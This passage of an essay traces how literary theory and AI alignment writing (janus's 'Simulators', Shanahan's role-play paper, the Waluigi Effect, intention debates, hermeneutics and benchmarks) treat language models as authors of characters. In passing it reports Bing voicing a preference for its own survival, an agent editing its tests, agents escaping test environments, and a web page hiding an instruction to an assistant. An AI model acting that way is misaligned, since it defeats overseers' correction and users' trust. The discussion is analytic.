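In September 2022, three months before Andreas's paper, janus published "Simulators", the essay that gave alignment researchers their vocabulary. It appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many of them discuss their work. The essay calls the predicting model a *simulator* and the people, characters and processes in its text *simulacra*. Janus quoted Chalmers's remark about the chameleon and compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge rather than a limit of the laws. Likewise, one character's wrong answer doesn't show that the model could not have produced the right answer through another character.

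The comparison also explains how a character can have a goal that the model lacks. In the formula, an author's or character's goals affect only p(x | a, c), the probability of the text that follows if that author is writing. Training compares the whole sum with what a real person wrote. When a murderer in a crime novel lies to a detective, training adjusts the model's parameters to give accurate probabilities to both the murderer's next lie and the detective's next question. The murderer is trying to escape and the detective to catch him, but an accurate prediction lowers the loss equally whichever of them succeeds.

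Janus stated this as the *prediction orthogonality thesis*. It adapts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine with any level of intelligence could have more or less any goal. According to janus, a model that aims at prediction "can simulate agents who optimize toward any objectives, with any degree of optimality", up to the limit of the model's own power. A strong model can therefore play a weak character, such as a beginner at chess, because predicting a beginner's moves well means predicting the blunders. Better prediction does not make the characters kinder, since a model that gets better at predicting people also gets better at predicting swindlers.

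Some people who had used GPT-3 extensively, including Gwern Branwen, described it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus thought there was no need to assume such an agent. An agent that wanted to predict text well would have reasons to make the text easier to predict, to improve itself and to resist shutdown. GPT-3's training gave it no such reasons, because the training text already existed and nothing GPT-3 might have written could have made the next passage easier to predict.

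This argument applies to base models, and it assumes that training on prediction produces a model with no other aim. Reinforcement learning, which taught the coding agent to edit its tests, differs because the model's own answers affect its training. Janus listed the effect of such methods as an open question.

Critics on LessWrong also objected to the word "simulator" because it suggests that the model predicts a text by acting out the process that produced it. Sometimes that can't work. For example, a web page might print a hash of a password, followed by the password itself. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the password but almost impossible to reverse. The person who made the page started with the password, but the model would have to reverse the hash to predict the next line, and imagining that person doesn't help it do so. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2023.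 If predicting a text can be harder than writing it, the model's abilities need not be limited to those of the people who wrote its training data.

### Role play, a false friend and an unfinished character

In May 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds) brought these ideas to a wider scientific audience. Murray Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and his coauthors had written the two 2021 papers. *Nature* published a version later in 2023, and researchers were still citing it in 2026, for instance in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*.

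Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to an actor who improvises rather than one who has studied a part. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot with no hidden notes only has to give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits. If the guesser has it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. Similarly, they argued, a chatbot keeps open all the characters that fit the conversation so far instead of settling on one.

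This led to advice on how to tell why a chatbot has said something false. If it is making something up, its answer will vary widely when someone regenerates it several times, whereas if it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answer will stay much the same. To spot a chatbot that is playing a liar, one has to question it while posing as different people. A dishonest car dealer lies about the mileage to a buyer who doesn't know the mileage and about the age to a buyer who doesn't know the age, so someone who poses as both buyers can catch him.

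Shanahan and colleagues wrote that a base model has no authentic voice underneath its roles, and that with chatbots it is "role-play all the way down". Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They argued that a machine that only plays a character with a survival instinct can still do as much harm as a person who has one, once it can send email or move money. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* have also made the AI that turns on people a familiar role. Like janus, they were writing about base models, and they warned that later training might blur the distinction between simulator and simulacra.

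Nardo's March 2023 post *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* dealt with whether a mentor is good or evil. Waluigi is the scheming double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo claimed that training a model to have a trait, such as politeness, makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. Polite words fit a polite character, but they also fit a rude character pretending to be polite, and such pretenders are common in fiction. Because a single rude line rules out the sincere character and polite lines never rule out the pretender, Nardo concluded that any long enough conversation would end with the model playing the pretender.

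Readers found the mistake using the same arithmetic that applies to the encyclopedia. Suppose the sincere character is always polite, the pretender is polite half the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Each polite line doubles the odds in favor of the sincere character, so after ten polite lines the odds are 1,024 to 1. The chance that a rude line ever appears never exceeds one half, however long the conversation goes on. Nardo agreed that the change was not inevitable.

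One reader then pointed out that the claim could still partly hold, because a model can take in only a limited stretch of text. If it took in only the last ten lines, the odds could never rise above 1,024 to 1, and every new line would have at least one chance in 2,050 of being rude. In an endless conversation, the pretender would eventually slip, and a model that took its own rude line as evidence might then stay rude. Real models can take in far more than ten lines, which makes the effect weaker. The evidence from chatbots was mixed. Nardo cited conversations in which Bing turned rude and stayed rude, but a reader who had provoked ChatGPT into one bad answer found that it soon behaved properly again.

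As a remedy, another reader proposed training later models on many conversations in which an AI assistant stays helpful, to give them a better pattern to follow. GPT-3's training text contained few such conversations, so the model had to build the character out of people and fiction.

In June 2025, *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025) made this gap its main subject. A model that writes as a detective can draw on thousands of detectives, but when researchers wrote sample conversations with an AI assistant in 2021, hardly any such assistants existed, so the model had very little to go on. One reader summarized the 2025 piece as saying that the character started out badly underspecified and that models filled it in partly from whatever people said about language models. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that he agreed with nearly all of it, but not with the idea that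 talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

Sam Marks, also of Anthropic, joined the same discussion. Eight months later he and two colleagues published the essay on persona selection, which names *the void* among its predecessors. They describe language models as "actors or authors" and the assistant as one of the models' characters, and offer experimental evidence for this view.

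### Three ideas and their dates

The claim that humanists had thought of all this long before conflates three ideas with different histories: that a text needs no thinking subject behind it, that a language model is a record of a culture, and that an author, or whatever takes the author's place, is distinct from the characters. The table gives an early statement of each, though there may be earlier ones.

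| Idea | Before large language models | About GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text without a subject | Barthes and Calvino, 1967 | Khoo, July 2020 |
| The model as a record of culture | Digital humanists with word vectors, by 2018 | Rini, July 2020 |
| Author and character as distinct | Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1946 | Chalmers, July 2020; Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021 |

Humanists were the first to publish the idea of a text without a subject, and Calvino applied it to a machine. The philosopher Justin Khoo put it more harshly in the July 2020 collection, writing that bots speak only "in the sense that parrots do", because they string symbols together without intending to communicate anything. Eight months later, Bender and colleagues called language models stochastic parrots, although people have long compared empty speech to a parrot's. Khoo concluded from this lack of intent that governments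 may regulate bots without violating anyone's free speech.

The idea of language models as a record of culture has a more mixed history. Digital humanists were already using word vectors to study the past when GPT-3 appeared. But the first clear statement about GPT-3 in the table comes from another philosopher, Regina Rini, who called it a statistical representation of "the contents of millions of minds" and said that talking to it was close to talking to the zeitgeist. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* quoted both her and Chalmers. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell wrote that GPT-3 approximates the way people have used language in books, articles and internet comments. Underwood's paper came eight months later and developed the idea much further.

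Literary critics had distinguished authors from characters long before alignment researchers did. In Robert Browning's poem "My Last Duchess", a duke hints that he had his wife killed, and competent readers attribute the killing to the duke, not to Browning. Hayles was trained in this tradition, yet her 2022 essay on GPT-3 described the program itself as hesitating and doubting. Philosophers and AI researchers applied the distinction to language models earlier and more consistently than she did.

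They also added things that critics had never needed, such as assigning probabilities to the possible speakers of a text and asking how fast the evidence for one of them builds up. Unlike Browning's duke, a chatbot character with an email account can harm real people. Humanists were the first to distinguish author from character, and the people who studied GPT-3 were the first to use that distinction to predict what a machine would do.

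### What the alignment writers had read

The list of writers cited in Anthropic's essay consists of janus, Andreas, Shanahan, nostalgebraist, Hubinger and Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher. Their works contain more literary theory than the list does, but less than their vocabulary suggests.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* lists "semiotics", the study of signs, as a keyword. It uses "signifier" for any pattern in a prompt that calls up a task, such as "translate". Saussure used the term for the sound of a word, as opposed to the idea it is paired with. None of the paper's 27 references is to Saussure or any literary theorist. The word had evidently become common enough to use without knowing or needing the theory it came from.

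The other paper of that month, by Reynolds and McDonell, does cite literary theory. It refers to "Nonlinearity and literary theory", a 1994 essay by Espen Aarseth, a scholar of electronic literature, and to research on hypertext fiction, in which readers choose their own path by clicking links. Reynolds and McDonell borrowed the branching story from this work, but they cite no critic for the idea of many authors.

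Andreas relies on philosophers, including Paul Grice and J. L. Austin on what speakers do with words and Michael Bratman on intention. Shanahan and colleagues quote Walt Whitman's line about containing multitudes and cite a book about science in Hollywood films. They cite janus on simulacra and Nardo on story patterns.

Janus's essay "Simulators" quotes a sentence about reproducing the real from miniature units and memory banks, which a footnote credits to *Simulacra and Simulation*, by the French theorist Jean Baudrillard. The essay that made "simulacra" a technical term in alignment therefore has a documented link to cultural theory, but a thin one. Baudrillard was worried about a society in which copies have replaced reality, while janus was trying to separate a predictor from the things it predicts. Janus also wrote that the word "simulator" had come to them after hours of playing with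 GPT-3.

Nardo borrowed more from literary theory, writing in reply to readers that "structural narratology" was all that a language model does, meaning that it works out how stories of a given type go. *The Waluigi Effect* and the discussion below it also use Derrida's phrase that there is no *hors-texte*, or "outside-text", which helped Nardo see a practical problem. A developer who wants true answers might write in the prompt that everything in this story is completely factual. But that sentence is also part of the text, and many novels begin with similar assurances, so a model has no special reason to treat it as a guarantee. One reader suggested a marker that occurs nowhere on the internet, but it would mean nothing until developers had attached it to many true statements, and it might still fail on questions whose answers nobody knows.

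The discussion contains other traces of literary criticism. One reader suspected that the post's title came from a joke essay offering a postmodern analysis of Waluigi. Another asked why Nardo didn't use plain literary terms, such as "story" and "story-generator", instead of bringing in quantum physics.

Reynolds and McDonell, janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues never cite Booth, Wimsatt or Beardsley, the critics whose ideas were closest to theirs. Marks and colleagues come very near to Booth when they discuss a story about Linda and David, two rivals for a job. To continue the story, they write, a model has to represent what Linda and David want and what the story's "implicit author" wants. Booth had called this figure the implied author in 1961. Marks and colleagues may have remembered the term, but independent rediscovery is at least as likely. Most people who have taken a literature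 class know that a narrator is not the novelist, and people using GPT-3 were constantly reminded of the distinction, since it could play Sarah and Bob in the same minute.

The two groups also drew on some of the same sources. Hayles took most of her examples of GPT-3's writing from Branwen's website, which Reynolds and McDonell called the most comprehensive survey of what the model could do. Reynolds and McDonell also learned from the players of *AI Dungeon*, whom Hua and Raley had studied in 2020. People who look at the same samples may well reach similar conclusions without reading one another.

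A few people moved between the fields. Askell, who was writing as a philosopher when she described Sarah and Bob, became first author of the 2021 paper with the fourteen sample conversations. William Benzon, a literary scholar who had written a working paper on GPT-3 in 2020, later posted about language models on LessWrong.

One of Benzon's posts starts from Bender and colleagues' claim that machine text has no communicative intent. Benzon had accepted the claim while denying that the models were parrots, but an argument on the forum changed his view. He recalls that literary critics in the last century tried to settle disputes about meaning by appealing to what authors intended, but had no good way of finding this out, since many authors were dead and some were unknown. The critic Paul de Man remarked that an intention can't pass from author to reader the way wine passes from a jar to a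 glass. Benzon concluded that it may be up to readers whether a language model's text has meaning.

The post drew four comments. One person answered that later training probably does give a model communicative intent. Another proposed that a text only partly determines its meaning, because readers may lack knowledge of the writer's culture, and asked whether this left anything out. Someone replied that readers also find meanings the writer never intended, as when people take the story of Adam and Eve to be for or against feminism.

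## Intention and authorship after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

Benzon had asked on LessWrong whether readers can find meaning in a text that nobody meant. Literary critics had been arguing about this for forty years, using a thought experiment in which waves leave a poem on a beach, and they returned to the question because of ChatGPT.

### A poem on the beach

In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagined someone walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the second stanza as it recedes. The walker could conclude that some agent, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, meant to write the poem, or that erosion made the marks. Knapp and Michaels argued that if erosion made them, the marks are only "accidental likenesses of language" and mean nothing.

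Knapp and Michaels wanted to persuade critics to give up literary theory. They thought theory began when critics separated what a text means from what its author intended, and then looked for methods of getting from one to the other. Knapp and Michaels held that the two are identical, so critics need no such method. Wimsatt and Beardsley had told critics to ignore the poet's intention when judging a poem, but for Knapp and Michaels, anyone who reads a poem has already assumed an intention.

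The essay also mentions computers, in a passage that the literary scholar Lisa Siraganian quotes in *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* (2021). Knapp and Michaels wrote that there is no language without intention, so "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions". Literary theory can't settle that issue, because it depends on facts about computers. Experiments like the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes are the sort of evidence needed. "Against Theory" therefore doesn't rule out machine language, though people who know only its beach example may think it does.

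The critic Toril Moi objected that people recognize the words in the sand as words straight away, and asked how she was supposed to turn them back into mere marks. Siraganian replied that by reading the words, Moi had already treated them as intended, whatever she thought she was doing. Stanley Fish, who had once argued that readers make meaning, sided with Knapp and Michaels in 2005 and gave his own example, a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. He wrote that once people learn that erosion made the marks, they lose all interest in interpreting them.

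That is probably true of rocks, but hundreds of millions of people interpret ChatGPT's replies and follow its recommendations even though they know a machine produces them. Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his two-year-old daughter. It replies with a dose three times too high, and he gives it to her. If the chatbot has no intentions, then by Knapp and Michaels's reasoning it gave him no advice, and the sentence he read has no author. This conclusion has a legal use, although it doesn't help the father.

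### Free speech for Siri

Siraganian was answering *Robotica* (2018), in which the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argued that the US Constitution should protect the output of programs such as Siri and Alexa as free speech. They borrowed their main premise from the reader-response critics of the 1970s, who held that readers give a text its meaning. Collins and Skover reasoned that if an iPhone's owner finds Siri's answer meaningful and useful, it doesn't matter that Siri intended nothing. In their version of the wave poem, a woman on a beach during political unrest finds a peace sign made by the tide, and it means something to her even though nobody drew it.

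Siraganian imagined a Siri that answers every question with the QAnon story about Satan-worshipping elites. Under Collins and Skover's test, the law should protect this answer if the average person finds it useful. In a December 2020 poll, 17% of American adults thought the story was true and 37% didn't know. She also pointed out that companies like Google would benefit, because the government has much less power to regulate speech than to regulate products. Google had already paid for a paper arguing that the First Amendment protects search results.

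In the fever medicine case, Collins and Skover's theory places the meaning of the reply with the father, who read it, and gives the company a reason to defend the reply as protected speech. Critics who moved meaning from authors to readers usually thought of this as a liberation, but they were thinking of novels. Siraganian regards Siri as part of a product that Apple sells, so a regulator could treat a chatbot that gives dangerous doses much like a faulty thermometer. In 2020, Justin Khoo had already drawn the same conclusion about regulating bots.

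One difficulty with the thermometer example is that someone has to read the reply to show that it was dangerous. The marks on the father's screen can hurt a child only because English-speaking parents will take them for a number of milliliters. Siraganian can accept this, since manufacturers are expected to foresee how people will use a product, including by mistake. But it means that even someone who holds that the reply isn't language has to ask how readers understood it to find out what harm it did.

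### The forum of June 2023

Seven months after ChatGPT's release, *Critical Inquiry*, the journal that had published "Against Theory", returned to the essay's wave example with ChatGPT in place of the wave. The literary scholar Matthew Kirschenbaum edited the forum, *Again Theory* (2023), on the journal's blog. The subtitle gave its subject as language, meaning and intent "in the time of stochastic parrots". Siraganian wrote about "accidental and parasitic language", and the German literary scholar Hannes Bajohr called his post "When in Doubt, Go to the Beach". Knapp and Michaels replied on June 30 with "Here is a wave poem that I wrote . . . I hope you like it!", a title that sounds like a chatbot's answer.

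Kirschenbaum's starting point made intention the main subject. In *Presence in Language Learning Models*, Katz (2023), who teaches writing at Quinnipiac University, thought Kirschenbaum wanted to revive an old dispute by bringing back the commonsense view of language that theorists had set out to fight. Katz found this limiting because it keeps people trying to draw a line between humans and computers, as in the Turing test.

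Katz had a better objection to the claim that meaning and intention are identical, drawn from his own classroom. A student who writes an essay intends to complete the assignment and get a good grade. Her teacher may see that she has copied the sound of academic prose and filled the gaps with phrases from high school. That may well be the best reading of the essay, but the student wouldn't recognize it as anything she meant. If so, a good reading can go beyond the author's intention even when the author is present. Engineers who investigate the wrong dose would have to read the same way, asking which patterns the model had learned and from where.

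In *Dumb Meaning*, Bajohr (2023) took a position between the two explanations of the wave poem. He objected to the assumption that a machine could relate to the world only in the way people do, and used "dumb meaning" for the limited kind of meaning he thinks the models have. On this view, the chatbot's reply can be about a dose of medicine, in a limited sense, without anyone having meant it. That seems closer to how the father would describe the reply than "accidental likeness" does, but it does not address who is responsible for the dose.

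### Underwood's victory lap

*The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (Underwood 2023) imagined a graduate student who slept through the forty years from 1982 to 2022. On waking, the student might think that large language models had proved cultural theory right. For much of the twentieth century, linguists, critics and anthropologists had argued that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and not just a tool for expressing thoughts they already have. Computer scientists had mostly tried to imitate an individual mind, but language models succeeded by imitating a huge collection of writing. Underwood thought the structuralists had earned the right to celebrate, and found it ironic that humanists trained on Foucault were now uniting behind "Stochastic Parrots" to oppose a theory that their own disciplines had invented.

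Underwood also reached the unexpected conclusion that Knapp and Michaels's "Against Theory" is closer to Barthes than to the parrot paper. Bender and colleagues think that words need an intention behind them, which implies that words and intention are separate, whereas Knapp and Michaels deny that anyone can separate them.

The models show how much of people's use of language a system can learn from texts alone. But they are weaker evidence that meaning is entirely collective, because nearly every text they learned from was written by someone who was trying to say something.

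Underwood makes his most useful point in a qualification near the end. OpenAI needed to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT because models work better when they can distinguish their own words from someone else's. If authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, he wrote, predicting the next word should have been enough.

The father's question shows why. If he types it into GPT-3, the model may well continue his worried post, describing the child's rash and asking whether to call a doctor, because nothing in the text marks the end of his turn and the start of someone else's. To make an assistant, developers put markers around each turn of a conversation and train the model to supply the assistant's turns. The model then has to keep track of who said what. When the father writes that he has already given two spoonfuls, the assistant should take into account that he did so, rather than carry on writing as a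 parent. Underwood wrote that ChatGPT has had to rebuild a provisional "author-function", and compared this to Foucault, who also found that he couldn't do without one.

Distinguishing who wrote which part of a text also matters for safety. Suppose a father asks an assistant about a medicine, and the assistant looks it up on a web page where someone has hidden an instruction to recommend a particular brand. The assistant needs to recognize that the instruction came from the web page and not from the father, whereas a model that only continues text doesn't need to track who wrote what.

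Underwood's contrast is a little too neat, because GPT-3 is better described as having too many possible authors than as having none. Andreas had shown that even a small network trained only to predict text learns to represent what kind of author wrote its input. Post-training selected one of these possible authors and taught the model which lines belonged to that author.

The name "ChatGPT" groups millions of replies together, as an author's name would, but the authorities can't punish the assistant as they could the authors Foucault described. It can write "I recommend" and apologize when it gets a drug dose wrong, but nobody can fine it or take away its license. A company might find it convenient to blame such an author.

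### Readers who can no longer assume a person

*On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts* (Bajohr, 2024) examines what readers assume about authors, whereas Underwood had asked what information about authors a machine needs. Bajohr's evidence begins in 1959, when Theo Lutz, a student of the philosopher Max Bense, programmed a computer in Stuttgart to combine words from Kafka's *The Castle* at random. It produced sentences such as "Not every castle is old." Lutz called the results "Stochastic Texts", 62 years before the term "stochastic parrots" appeared.

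The next year Lutz used the same method to make a Christmas poem, which he published in a youth magazine, signed "electronus" and without explanation. One reader complained about the magazine's taste for modern poets. Another admitted to not understanding the poem but had the impression "that there is something behind it". Only one recognized it as a computer's work. Bajohr infers that readers bring to any unknown text a *standard expectation* that a human wrote it and wanted to say something. They had never noticed this expectation because until then there had been no alternative to it.

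Bajohr distinguishes being human from wanting to say something, and the Twitter account @horse_ebooks shows why. Its followers believed it was a broken spam program and loved the accidental wisdom of tweets such as "Everything happens so much". Many were disappointed to learn that artists had been writing the tweets, even though, according to Knapp and Michaels, human authorship gave the tweets meaning.

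Bajohr thinks the standard expectation will give way to doubt, as people start to wonder whether a machine wrote each text they read. He doesn't think this doubt can last, because people can't bear permanent uncertainty. Since no technical test can remove it, they may eventually stop caring and read what he calls *post-artificial* texts only for what they say. He admits this is speculation, but points out that people already read street signs and weather forecasts this way. He expects the change to reach literature last, because its readers care most about having a human author.

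For the father, doubt would be the safest of these attitudes. If he assumes that a person wrote the reply, he will trust the dose because people ordinarily vouch for their words. Bajohr cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker implicitly claims to be sincere. If the father is indifferent to where the dose came from, he can judge only by the reply itself, but he doesn't know the right dose, and a false answer can look exactly like a true one. In November 2022 Meta took down Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, after three days because it had been writing nonsense in the authoritative style of science.

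However, people can stop caring who wrote a text and still expect someone to be responsible for it. A street sign has no author, but if it shows the wrong speed limit, drivers know which authority to complain to. Similarly, the father cares little who wrote the sentence about the medicine. He needs to know whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and a post-artificial reader could still ask that.

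Two later works also consider how machine text looks. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues that the models' calculation of meaning has a fundamentally different place in our world from human language, even when the two look alike on the surface. Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, proposes to study that surface for its own sake. He mentions a potential plateau in machine learning and argues that the models affect society through text nobody can tell from human writing, rather than through any approach to superintelligence. The plateau didn't come, and by the next summer AI agents were escaping from their test environments. His emphasis suits the father's case, where the harm comes from a convincing surface, much better than it suits the agents' escapes.

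### Borges's double and the dead author

In Jorge Luis Borges's parable "Borges and I", a private man called Borges complains about a famous writer called Borges, who is gradually taking over his life. Whatever the private man loves becomes material for the writer. He thinks even the good pages no longer belong to either of them, "but rather to language itself, or to tradition". The parable ends: "I am not sure which of us it is that's writing this page." In an earlier draft the verb was "has written", and Borges changed the tense in his own hand.

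Raley and Samolsky (2024), in *Borges and AI*, read this as a parable of authorship in the age of language models. (Rita Raley also studied GPT-2's code with Hua.) Just as the private Borges gave his life to the famous one, writers have given their published work to the companies that train the models, though the companies never asked. Raley and Samolsky also worry about their future work. When they gave ChatGPT their title and abstract, it produced some of the themes they had developed in the essay. They describe alternating between surrendering to the machine and believing that its output is merely artifice.

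The parable explains well what writers stand to lose. It also fits the doctors and parents whose advice was used to train the chatbot, and who have no control over what it does with their words. But if a page belongs to language itself, as the parable suggests, the injured child's father has no one in particular to ask for a correction. That hardly matters for a story by Borges, but other parents will read the wrong dose if nobody corrects it.

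Duman and colleagues come to a similar position through Barthes. They suggest that the AI author "is already dead", because no consciousness stands behind its text, and that this makes it less different from a human author than people think. In their view, authorship is relational, and other texts, readers, institutions and now machines all take part in it. They return to Foucault's closing question of what difference it makes who is speaking. It may matter less for poems than people suppose. They cite an experiment in which half the judges failed to recognize work by Dickinson, Dryden, Tennyson and Shakespeare as human. But it matters a great deal in medicine, where the father would want to know whether a pharmacist had checked the number.

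Duman and colleagues write about literature, not medical liability, but they describe a practice that would help. Publishers expect the person who puts their name to a text to take responsibility for all of it, whoever or whatever drafted it. A hospital that offers a chatbot to parents could likewise take responsibility for everything the chatbot tells them. Relational authorship threatens responsibility only if people also divide the blame among everyone involved, so that no one bears enough of it to have to pay for the child's treatment.

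An essay on ChatGPT and poststructuralism in the art magazine Outland runs together two issues, whether a text needs a speaker to give it meaning and whether someone must answer for it. Bender and the writer Ian Bogost had complained that the models don't understand language. The essay dismisses their complaints as old-fashioned logocentrism, Derrida's term for the faith that a living speaker guarantees the meaning of words. According to the essay, people now have writing without a living voice "to animate and answer for what comes to be written". But readers may still need someone to answer for a text even if they can do without a voice that animates it.

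### What the chatbot is for

The wave poem must be the work of either a speaker or an accident, and neither fits a chatbot well. A wave that left a Wordsworth poem on the sand would be a freak event, but a chatbot gives an apt reply to nearly every question because people spent years and billions of dollars making it do so. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a philosophical essay that draws on long conversations with GPT-5, argues that those people's purposes are a source of meaning.

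The essay's first example is an email sent to an account shared by a father and son, both called Samuel. Their bank's computer addressed it to "SAMUEL", and nobody at the bank was thinking of either man. The name still refers to only one of them, because he filled in a form and the bank set up a system to write to its customers. Similarly, a thermostat's display, "The temperature is 70.3 F", can be true although the thermostat intends nothing, because it was built to state the temperature. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls what a thing is supposed to do its *proper function*. The essay argues that a chatbot's proper function is to give true answers to people's questions, and that its sentences can therefore be true or false.

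If lightning struck a swamp and happened to assemble an exact copy of ChatGPT, the copy would produce the same sentences, but nobody would have designed it or trained it on what people had written. Its sentences would therefore have no meaning, like the poem on the beach. The critic Paul de Man made a similar point when he compared a text's intention to that of a chair, which is for sitting on, no matter who sits there. Katz quotes the comparison in his discussion of the forum.

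This account handles the wrong dose better than the others. The reply means what it seems to mean, and it is false, just as a thermostat's display is false if it shows 60 degrees in a 70-degree room. No person wrote the sentence, but a company built the system that produced it and intended that system to get such things right. The false dose is therefore a defect, and whoever designed and sold the chatbot is responsible for it.

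The weak point is the claim about what the designers intended. Post-training rewards answers that people rate highly, and these may be false. If people prefer a confident number to advice to ring a pharmacist, a chatbot that supplies the number is doing what its training rewarded. And if meaning depended on what a company declared, a notice that its chatbot is not intended for medical use would make the dose it gives meaningless. It makes more sense to judge intention by what the developers trained and tested the model to do, so that a company that trains its chatbot to answer medical questions can't make the answers meaningless with a disclaimer.

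The essay also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works. Its author recognizes that the model can't observe its own workings and is repeating what engineers have published, which makes the general description fairly reliable. But repeating published material wouldn't be enough to explain why a model gave one particular answer, such as the wrong dose. Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving this kind of explanation when it wrongly described how it had done an addition.

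Bender would reject the whole argument because she denies that the reply has any meaning. In a lecture at a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) said that language models only mimic the use of language and have almost no appropriate uses in medicine. But her view also places responsibility on the people who sold the chatbot or put it in front of parents, because on her account nobody else can be held responsible. The father's complaint therefore doesn't depend on philosophers agreeing about whether the dose meant anything. It would fail only if a court accepted that the meaning was all his own, that the words belonged to everyone, or that the chatbot itself was responsible.

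## Hermeneutics and the evaluation of language models, 2022 to 2026

*Hermeneutics* is the theory of interpretation, or how a reader gets from words to a meaning. The critics who argued about ChatGPT and intention mostly asked a different question, whether a machine's words can mean anything. Hermeneutics grew out of methods for reading the Bible, the classics and the law. Since 2022, scholars have used it to ask whether a language model can understand a text and how to judge a model's answers when no single answer is right. The second question matters more for safety, because a model can do well on a test with an answer key and still give some people bad advice.

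### The circle and the horizon

A woman opens a letter from her fiancé that begins "I have always admired your patience," and she takes this as a compliment. The last paragraph breaks off the engagement, and when she rereads the first line, she sees it as preparation for bad news. Her idea of the whole letter came from its parts, and her reading of each part depended on her idea of the whole. This is called the *hermeneutic circle*. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, credits the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher with putting it at the center of a general theory of understanding. Schleiermacher hoped readers could use it to recover what an author had in mind.

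The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave up that aim. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argued that every reader brings *prejudgements* to a text from their language, upbringing and history, and that these make understanding possible. The woman could not follow the letter if she didn't already know what an engagement is and how people end one. Her prejudgements may also be wrong, as her first guess was, and further reading can correct them.

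Gadamer called the range of what a person can see from her place in history her *horizon*. In his view, understanding is a conversation in which the reader questions the text, finds her assumptions challenged, and ends up with a view that was neither hers nor the text's at the start. He called this a *fusion of horizons*. It takes place within a tradition, because earlier readers have shaped what she expects to find.

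### Whether a model can have a tradition

In 2024 Phillip Pinell used Gadamer to argue that language models have not acquired natural language. According to Razeghi's review of the field, Pinell finds that they lack a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of speakers, and a historical tradition. Whether models genuinely understand is the question in dispute, so their lack of understanding can't count as a reason. The lack of a tradition is a better reason. A rabbi who interprets a religious law belongs to the community that will live by the ruling, and other rabbis may reject it. A model that produces the same ruling doesn't belong to that community and loses nothing if the ruling is bad. Birhane and McGann had made a similar point about speakers who have something at stake.

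One could answer that the training text is the model's tradition. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) takes a middle position and calls the training data a "distorted analogue" of a reader's historical horizon. The model's horizon comes from statistical regularities rather than from a life, and the groups and languages that supplied the most text shape it most. This seems about right. A model's prejudgements resemble those Gadamer described, since the model could not process a sentence without them and they lead to errors about people who wrote little of its training text.

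Other scholars think it doesn't matter whether the model understands what it writes. Leah Henrickson and Albert Meroño-Peñuela argued in 2022 that computer-generated texts draw attention to the meaning that emerges as people read and use them. Rafal Maciag wrote in 2024 that every meaningful text is autonomous, whatever its origin. Both positions resemble Paul Ricœur's view that writing frees a text from its author and original situation, so that new readers can make it their own. But Maciag also saw a difficulty. A historian can work out roughly when an anonymous pamphlet was written and which quarrel it belonged to. A paragraph from a chatbot has no such background, and a reader who sees it without its prompt has little else to help interpret it.

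Pinell writes about what happens in the machine and Maciag writes about what happens to its reader, so both can be right. Razeghi combines the two arguments by reserving the word "understanding" for people and treating a model's reading of a text as a proposal that someone must check.

*Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) says that models "do" interpretation, though not as people do it. It describes the hermeneutic circle as being at work in self-attention, the step in which a transformer adjusts each token's vector to other tokens. The comparison is loose for GPT-type models, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A model that reaches the broken engagement can't revise its vector for the earlier word "patience". It can form a new reading only at later tokens, or by writing out a second interpretation, as a reasoning model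 might.

### Benchmarks with one right answer

A typical benchmark scores every model's answers to the same questions against a key. Kommers and colleagues, a group of nearly forty that includes Underwood, Bunz and many other humanists, accept this method for tasks with a single solution. They object to using it for cultural tasks, such as writing a letter or composing a song, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as good. In their view, AI researchers usually treat culture as an extra variable, such as a bias to remove or a user preference to satisfy, although nearly everything a general-purpose chatbot writes depends on culture.

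They name three features of interpretation that an answer key doesn't account for. *Situatedness* means that a text has meaning only in a context. A reader today experiences *Huckleberry Finn* differently than a 19th-century American did, and a chatbot has a particular point of view even if it seems to have none. *Plurality* means that several readings can be valid at once, since one community's bias may be another's values. *Ambiguity* means that readings conflict and the conflict is sometimes worth keeping. A program that has to determine whether "light" refers to brightness or weight should pick one, but a poem may need both senses.

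Kommers and colleagues overstate their case when they compare sorting a model's outputs into right and wrong to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*. The comparison suits a poem, but an answer that recommends a dangerous dose of fever medicine is wrong in every tradition.

They propose three principles for better benchmarks:

- **Benchmarks should be iterative.** Evaluators should follow a conversation over several turns, and should look at single exchanges as well as the model's average performance. One study they cite found that some humanlike behavior, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns.
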